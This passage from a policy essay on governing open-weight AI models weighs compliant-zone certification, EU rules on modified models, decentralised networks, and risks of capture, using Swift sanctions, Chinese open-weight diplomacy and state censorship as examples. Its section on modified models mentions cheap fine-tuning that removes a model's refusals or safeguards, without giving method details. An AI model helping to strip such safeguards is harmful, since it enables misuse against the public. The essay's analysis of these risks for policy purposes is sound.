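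Publishing weights would also hurt some companies more than others. Meta already plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, so it might get the protection for doing little more than it intended. Anthropic and OpenAI earn much of their money from models that nobody else can host. They would lose some customers to cheaper hosts, and rivals could study the weights.

The schedule would largely determine whether the plan worked. If an American company published its best model a year after launch, that model would be well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which trailed the best closed models by only about three months in early December. To compete, the company would have to publish within about three months of launch, when the model might still be one of its main products. Publishing that early would also give defenders less time to prepare.

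A company has to publish a model's weights only if the model passes the evaluation, so a company that would rather keep them private might be content to fail. Congress could withdraw legal protection after repeated failures, but that would pressure companies to declare dangerous models safe. It might be better to let a company that fails publish a weaker model instead. Although a government can withdraw legal protection from a company that breaks its promises, nobody can recall published weights if the evaluators make a mistake.

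An American antitrust exemption would be of little use to Moonshot and Z.ai, or to a small developer with no plans to cooperate with rivals. The proposal might draw customers away from Chinese models, but it would not bring the makers of those models into the compliant zone.

### Do the dangerous users stay outside?

The main objection to the two-zone idea is that it would mostly regulate people who were never likely to cause serious harm. A criminal who wants to use an AI model for an attack has no reason to join a scheme with identity checks.

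Its supporters can answer that most use passes through companies that want to stay within the law. Many people rent access to large models from hosts, which have bank accounts, business customers and reputations to protect. If the state regulates the hosts, it does not need every user to comply voluntarily.

There seem to be no public figures for how much open-weight use takes place on commercial hosts, company servers and personal devices. OpenRouter's figures show that hosted use is substantial, but they exclude what people run on their own machines. Download totals are a poor measure of use because one company may download the same file repeatedly, and some people never run the files they download.

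The answer probably depends on the size of the model. Rules for hosts would cover a much smaller share of use for a model that fits on a laptop than for one as large as Kimi K3.

Businesses may also not care much about a supplier's standing. According to Huxiu, Lindy cut its running costs by about 95% by moving from Claude to DeepSeek V4, and the Estonian company Floxy saved about 92% by moving to DeepSeek V3. Few firms would give up savings like that for a certificate. Some may not even know what they are using. Hodge (2026) reports in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* that regulators are concerned that companies unwittingly take on risk through open-source software that relies on Chinese AI. But a firm can keep most of the saving by running DeepSeek on a compliant host, even though DeepSeek itself has not joined any scheme.

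Even good figures on use would not be enough to estimate how many attacks regulation would prevent, because attackers may behave differently from other users. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95% of all use goes through compliant hosts and that these hosts stop every attack they carry. If attackers use compliant hosts as often as everyone else, the number of attacks falls by 95%. If nine in ten attackers run their own copies instead, it falls by only 10%. Regulators therefore need to know where attackers run their models as well as where most people do.

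Like a ban, the compliant zone would probably do more against careless businesses and unskilled criminals than against an intelligence service. Its value also depends on what is available in the outer zone, since an attacker can switch to a similar model that nobody has tested.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants compulsory tests instead. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July he called for "mandatory safety testing" and tighter controls on chips and distillation, without supporting a blanket ban on open weights. In *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), he calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good. Compulsory tests would cover a domestic developer who turned down a voluntary offer, but they would have no more power than a voluntary scheme over foreign developers with no business in the country or copies already public.

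A government could also start with a voluntary zone and decide in advance what would lead it to tighten the rules. In 2024 NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications, proposed collecting evidence on the risks of open models, comparing it with set thresholds, and acting if the risks became significant enough. This avoids restricting models without evidence, but the restrictions can come too late, because the evidence may be an attack using a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

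### When a certified model changes

The zones do not stay separate when someone alters a certified model. Microsoft (2026) published a letter that defends open weights but concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". The state then has to decide whether the original developer, the person who altered the model or the company that runs it is responsible for the result.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its legal provider only if the change significantly affects what the model can do or the systemic risk it poses. This is judged mainly by computation. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The modifier's paperwork then covers only the changes. But if the original posed systemic risk, the new version does too, and the modifier takes on the full safety duties.

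This rule spares thousands of small companies that adapt models to their own work. It also does not cover the way of making a model dangerous that takes the least compute. In the biology experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, the simulated attacks used at most 300 million tokens. A third of the original training would be about 183 billion tokens, roughly 600 times as many.

The test could also miss a large decentralised run. If nobody outside the company knows how much computation was used to train a systemic-risk model, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A network could use as much computation to alter such a model as Covenant-72B used for its entire training, and reach only a seventh of that limit.

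The Commission calls its one-third test "indicative", so it could argue that a much smaller change had greatly increased the risk. It also says that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until a case arises, someone who removes a model's safeguards in an afternoon will probably not count as its provider. They could still break other laws by using the model for fraud or hacking.

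The original developer may share some of the responsibility. The Commission justifies the one-third test partly because a developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large changes would affect systemic risk. That suggests a developer should foresee the effects of smaller changes, including the removal of refusals, and account for them in its pre-release risk assessment. But this applies only to models with systemic risk. If someone makes a smaller open model dangerous with a little training, quite possibly nobody has a duty under the Act to deal with the danger.

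Responsibility can also move without anyone changing the weights. Suppose a Chinese developer's licence clearly excludes the European market, and a company abroad builds the model into a product that it sells in Europe. Under the guidelines, that company becomes the model's provider. The Commission then at least has someone to contact, although the company may know very little about how the developer trained the model.

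A certificate should therefore apply to one exact file. Software can calculate a short digital fingerprint of the weights, and almost any change to them produces a different one. A host could compare the fingerprint with a public list before running the model. A certificate gives people a reason to leave the file unchanged, because they lose the benefit if they change it, whereas a ban on one exact file is easy to evade by changing the file. However, a company that corrects a harmless error would need a new certificate, so the certifier would need a quick procedure for small changes.

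A single request to a decentralised network can pass through both the compliant zone and the open one. Agora divided its model into seven stages held by different machines. Suppose a network answered questions this way, and 90% of the machines at each stage belonged to owners who had accepted the state's rules. If the software picked machines at random, only about 48% of requests (0.9^7) would pass through compliant machines alone. A hospital therefore could not rely on the 90% figure when sending patients' records through the network. The network would need a separate route with only compliant machines, and someone would have to decide which machines belonged on it.

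## Who could capture a participation regime, and what would prevent it?

Whoever decides which machines may handle a hospital's requests can favour some owners and shut out others. Capture happens when people use this kind of power to benefit one firm, state or group of insiders at the expense of everyone else who relies on the system. A government that takes part in shared AI infrastructure could be harmed by capture or be responsible for it.

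Capture could happen in four ways. Companies could win lenient treatment from a government that shares their profits. One powerful state could take over a system that many states use. A supplier could make its customers too dependent to leave. A government could use its own node or national model against its citizens.

### When the regulator owns shares

Suppose a safety agency delays OpenAI's next model, and the delay cuts the company's value by 10%. At the March valuation of $852 billion, a government that owned 5% would lose about $4.3 billion on paper. A government that owned half, as it would under Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, would lose about $43 billion. The agency may not care about that, but the finance ministry probably will, and both answer to the same president or prime minister.

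In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that public ownership would give companies more influence over the government, because officials would have reason to remove regulations, suppress competition and promote AI even where it was unsuitable. If Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the value of the public's stake would double too. The fund's managers would therefore want Nvidia to sell as many chips as possible at home and abroad, which would conflict with the government's restrictions on Nvidia's sales to China.

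The conflict could also affect open-weight models. The British magazine Prospect suggests that giving away 5% of OpenAI could be a bargain for Sam Altman if it encouraged Washington to ban Chinese models on national security grounds. Officials might have good security reasons for a ban, but outsiders could not easily tell whether the shares had influenced the decision. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that companies could use the government's seats on their boards to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors and to gain an advantage in winning public contracts.

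Most of the evidence for this conflict comes from other industries. Schneier cites Norway, where the government's dependence on oil companies has held back action on climate change. But Norway also taxes oil profits heavily, so its government would have a reason to protect the industry even if it owned no shares. American public pension funds are a better example. Their managers have a legal duty to earn money for pensioners, which in Schneier's view overwhelms any intention to steer companies towards the public interest.

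Senator Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, argues that voting shares and board seats would let the government block decisions that hurt citizens. People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank, argues that critics of state ownership contradict each other. Some expect the state to chase profit and regulate too little, while others expect it to meddle because officials have no money at stake. The think tank thinks the outcome depends on what the officials want, and argues that owners can act faster and more precisely than lawmakers. In his first term, for instance, President Trump stopped the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, from outsourcing some IT jobs.

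These are good reasons to think that ownership adds to a government's power, but they don't show that a government would use that power against its own financial interest. Keeping a few IT jobs cost the government little. People's Policy Project mentions state enterprises that put other goals ahead of profit, such as the US Postal Service, but the Postal Service does not pay Americans a yearly dividend. If a safety decision cut the value of Sanders's planned $7 trillion fund by 10%, the payment of just over $1,000 a person would fall by about $100, and voters would notice.

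It is also unclear how democratic the control would be. Todd Tucker, who supports public ownership, expects "greater democratic control". In reply, *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2026) predicts strong bureaucratic oversight, with a few government experts making complicated decisions without much transparency. It also predicts that foreigners would trust the companies less. A European who fears that Washington might cut off ChatGPT would probably worry more if Washington owned part of OpenAI.

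Schneier would raise money through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy that data centres use. To influence the industry, he would have public institutions build and run an "AI Public Option", which private companies would have to match or beat to win customers. Switzerland has made a start with Apertus, a language model that public servants and university researchers trained on an existing public supercomputer, using appropriately licensed data. Schneier concedes that Apertus does not seriously compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models on benchmarks, but rates it far higher on transparency and compliance with European law.

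This plan reduces the conflict without removing it. An energy tax raises more money when data centres use more energy, so the government would still gain from the industry's growth, though less from any one company's success. A government with its own model would also be regulating that model's competitors. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *How to build AI for democracy*, accept that public bodies can become corrupt, but point out that voters have some control over them. That is an advantage over a private company, provided the public model is good enough for people to use.

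### How Swift became a tool of sanctions

A system that belongs to members in many countries can still come under the control of one or two powerful governments. The best-documented example is Swift, a cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, trace its origins to other banks' fear of having to rely on a messaging system developed by First National City Bank of New York, now Citibank. European and American banks therefore founded Swift in 1973 and put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. By 2016 Swift served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

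In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, asked for access to Swift's records, and Swift refused. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records. Swift found the subpoenas hard to resist because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. For years the Treasury secretly used the records to trace terrorists' money.

Governments later also used Swift to cut banks off. In March 2012 the European Union, partly under American pressure, prohibited Swift from serving certain Iranian banks, and Swift disconnected them. Ten years later, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Swift disconnected seven Russian banks. Swift (2022) attributed this to decisions the EU had taken in consultation with Britain, Canada and the United States.

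Swift says it is neutral and that, as a Belgian company, it has to follow EU law. EU law explains what it did in 2012 and 2022, but not what it did in November 2018. By then the United States had left the nuclear agreement with Iran and wanted Iranian banks cut off again. The EU resisted, but Swift suspended some of the banks anyway. Swift says it did so to protect the stability of the global financial system, whereas Farrell and Newman describe the suspension as a response to the threat of American sanctions. Both explanations could be true, since sanctions on Swift might have disrupted payments everywhere.

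Farrell and Newman argue that networks tend to grow hubs like Swift even if nobody plans them. A new member gains most by joining the network that most others already use, so an early lead grows. A member that later wants to leave has to persuade many others to move with it. A state with authority over a hub can read what passes through it or cut others off. Farrell and Newman call these the "panopticon effect" and the "chokepoint effect".

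The state also needs suitable laws and institutions at home. When Farrell and Newman wrote in 2019, the United States could get data from its internet companies but had few legal means of making them cut off other countries, and it mostly didn't want to. The June 2026 order against Anthropic suggests that this restraint has weakened, at least for AI. *The Weaponized World Economy*, a Foreign Affairs article also by Farrell and Newman, warns that other powers can now use chokepoints against the United States.

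AI networks have hubs too. Bittensor's hub is the three people who hold the keys to its software. In Project Tapestry, every partner sends its changes to the same core, so a government with authority over the core could order it to reject one country's contributions or hand over its records. But a partner cut off from Tapestry would still have its copy of the model, whereas a bank cut off from Swift loses its usual way of sending payment instructions to other banks.

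Many people think Swift was right to disconnect Russian banks, but a government deciding whether to join a shared network still has to consider that others could use the same power against it.

### Free models and the paid services around them

A country that downloads a model instead of joining a shared network can still come to depend on the model's supplier. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China gives away weights as it once offered cheap telephone equipment, to draw countries into a wider "stack" of chips, cloud services and applications that cost money.

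In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national telephone network, without asking the government to liberalise the economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded enormous contracts without competition and faced more than a decade of repayments. It split a later contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power.

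Sharma sees the same approach in AI. Alibaba's free Qwen models bring customers to Alibaba Cloud. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a data format it had designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on their hardware on the day it came out. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt together with an Arabic language model, and promised to train 300,000 people in Pakistan. The "sovereign" AI system that Malaysia announced in 2025 was DeepSeek's model running on Huawei's chips. Malaysia withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

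This kind of dependence is easier to escape with open weights than with a telephone network, because a country can keep and modify its copy of the model. Sharma accepts this and calls the present dependence "shallow". Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, the main regional models in Southeast Asia deliberately mix American and Chinese bases, and many African projects rely on American clouds. American companies also run training programmes and put commercial conditions in their licences. The evidence therefore shows that Chinese companies are building a stack around their models, but not that any country has become unable to leave it.

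The freedom to keep and modify the weights has limits. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, so a company that wanted to serve a whole country might need Moonshot's consent. Sharma thinks a supplier's real power comes from the next release, which the country does not yet have.

That power is weak as long as the country can take its next model from another supplier. It grows if the country's engineers know only one supplier's tools and hundreds of local applications depend on one family of models. Delaying a switch can be expensive, as Congress found when it paid to remove Chinese equipment from rural American telephone networks. It first set aside $1.9 billion, but approved costs reached $4.98 billion and the work was still unfinished six years later. A ministry could measure its dependence by moving one service to a different model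 each year and recording the time and cost.

### Censorship and surveillance at home

A ministry that runs its own node doesn't have to worry that a foreign company will cut it off, but its citizens may be at greater risk. The ministry can record their questions and change the answers they receive, and there is no outside supplier that could refuse to take part.

Researchers who worked on a report for Freedom House, which monitors political rights, describe this danger in Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*. Their best evidence concerns censorship. China and Vietnam require foreign and domestic chatbots to follow the Communist Party's line on sensitive topics. In November 2025 the research lab Gazzetta found that DeepSeek's chatbot had more information than Gemini and ChatGPT about labour organising in China, but suppressed it more aggressively.

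If a model has been trained to withhold information it contains, someone with the weights may be able to undo that training, which could help a dissident as well as a criminal. But few citizens own the hardware to run a large model, and those who use the ministry's node cannot alter the model on it. The government can also put a separate filter in front of the model, which retraining the model would not remove.

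Much of the other evidence shows a risk rather than an abuse. A Thai government agency released Pathumma, a model trained to "understand Thai context and culture", in early 2025. Thai authorities heavily censor criticism of the monarchy, and Just Security expects these restrictions to appear in models whose developers give in to government pressure, but it does not report a test of Pathumma itself. Iran announced a national AI platform in March 2025, and a senior scientist on the project said it would work even if the country were completely disconnected from the global internet. That could protect Iran from sanctions, or make it easier for the government to cut Iranians off from the outside world. Britain also wants AI that nobody abroad can switch off, which is much the same technical feature.

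Tapestry's partners may also build private versions of the model that the others never see, so a government could use a model that others had helped to improve for surveillance. Chinese police have used AI-assisted facial recognition to track protests. The United Arab Emirates, which has a long history of monitoring human rights defenders, is building a huge AI centre that its officials say is essential for data sovereignty. Neither example involves a government misusing its node in a shared network.

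### What each safeguard can do

| Safeguard | Works best against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate shareholder and regulator | Companies seeking lenient treatment | Pressure from a leader who controls both |
| Voting caps | One member outvoting the rest | Orders from outside the voting system |
| Published orders and court review | Arbitrary or secret orders | Favours that need no order, and states without independent courts |
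| Independent audit | Hidden censorship and record-keeping | Governments that refuse auditors or ignore them |
| Time limits | Emergency powers and contracts that last too long | Harm done before the deadline |
| Right to leave with a working copy | A dominant state or supplier | The next release, and abuse of citizens at home |

The most widely accepted rules for state shareholders come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2015, revised 2024) calls for states to clearly separate their roles as owner and regulator, so that one body manages the shares and another writes the rules. State companies should get no exemption from the law. The guidelines acknowledge that regulators who act against state-controlled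 companies can cause friction inside the government.

The guidelines are not binding, and they cover only companies that a state owns or controls. The government's 9.9% of Intel or 5% of OpenAI would probably not count as control unless it came with special rights. A golden share might count, depending on what it let the government veto. A small stake can therefore create a conflict of interest that the guidelines do not cover.

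Separation is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of Sanders's bill, which would direct the shareholder to promote public safety and workers' welfare. The Senate text includes other protections. Commissioners would have to sell any AI shares, could not have worked for a covered company in the previous two years, and could lose their jobs only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. No political party could hold more than four of the seven seats. These rules would make it harder for a company to influence a commissioner, but the government as a whole would still want the fund to do well.

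Voting caps limit what one member can do from inside a network. At Swift, the six countries with the most shares can propose two directors each, the next ten can propose one each, and all other countries share three seats. No country therefore has more than two of the 25 seats, and the top six together have 12, one short of a majority. These caps did not stop the Treasury's subpoenas or the EU's orders, which bound Swift as a company regardless of how its board voted. Russia's central bank even belonged to a forum where central banks share information about overseeing Swift. In a token network, a rich holder can get around a cap by dividing tokens among many wallets.

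Publication and court review deal more directly with government orders, such as the June letter to Anthropic. Publicity is not always enough, though. After newspapers revealed in 2006 that the Treasury was reading Swift's records, European politicians objected on civil liberties grounds, but European governments came to accept the programme in return for a share of the information.

Lenient treatment is harder to expose, because a regulator that does nothing issues no order. A legislature could require the regulator to publish its reasons whenever it closes an investigation. The Sanders bill would make the fund publish its shareholder votes at least every quarter. But directors usually decide when to release a model, and the fund's annual report on its work in boardrooms could omit confidential company information.

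An audit helps only if the auditor asks the right question. Swift pays the accounting firm Deloitte to examine its security, risk management and resilience. This might reveal that a thief could get at the data, but not whether a government should have it. The auditor of a national model could repeat Gazzetta's experiment, comparing the information the model contains with the answers it gives. Just Security also recommends assessing the effect on human rights and collecting only the data that a service needs. Limiting collection is probably more reliable than any inspection, because nobody can misuse records that the ministry never kept.

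Time limits force those who hold a power to justify it again. Intelsat's founding treaty provided for a renegotiation within a few years, and the other members used that renegotiation to reduce American voting power. A network could let an order to disconnect a member expire after 30 days unless a court renewed it, and governments could sign shorter contracts than Ethiopia's. A deadline for selling shares might make matters worse, because a government that had to sell its stake by a certain year would have an extra reason to keep the price high until then.

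The right to leave with a working copy of the model is the best protection against a dominant state or supplier, as long as the country also has the chips and staff to run it. This right does not address a regulator's conflict of interest. It may also make it harder to stop a government from abusing its own citizens, because a consortium that expels a repressive government cannot take the model back. Citizens need their own way out, such as the freedom to use other models, but a government can take that away. Belarus, for example, ordered that every website hosted outside the country be blocked before its January 2025 election.
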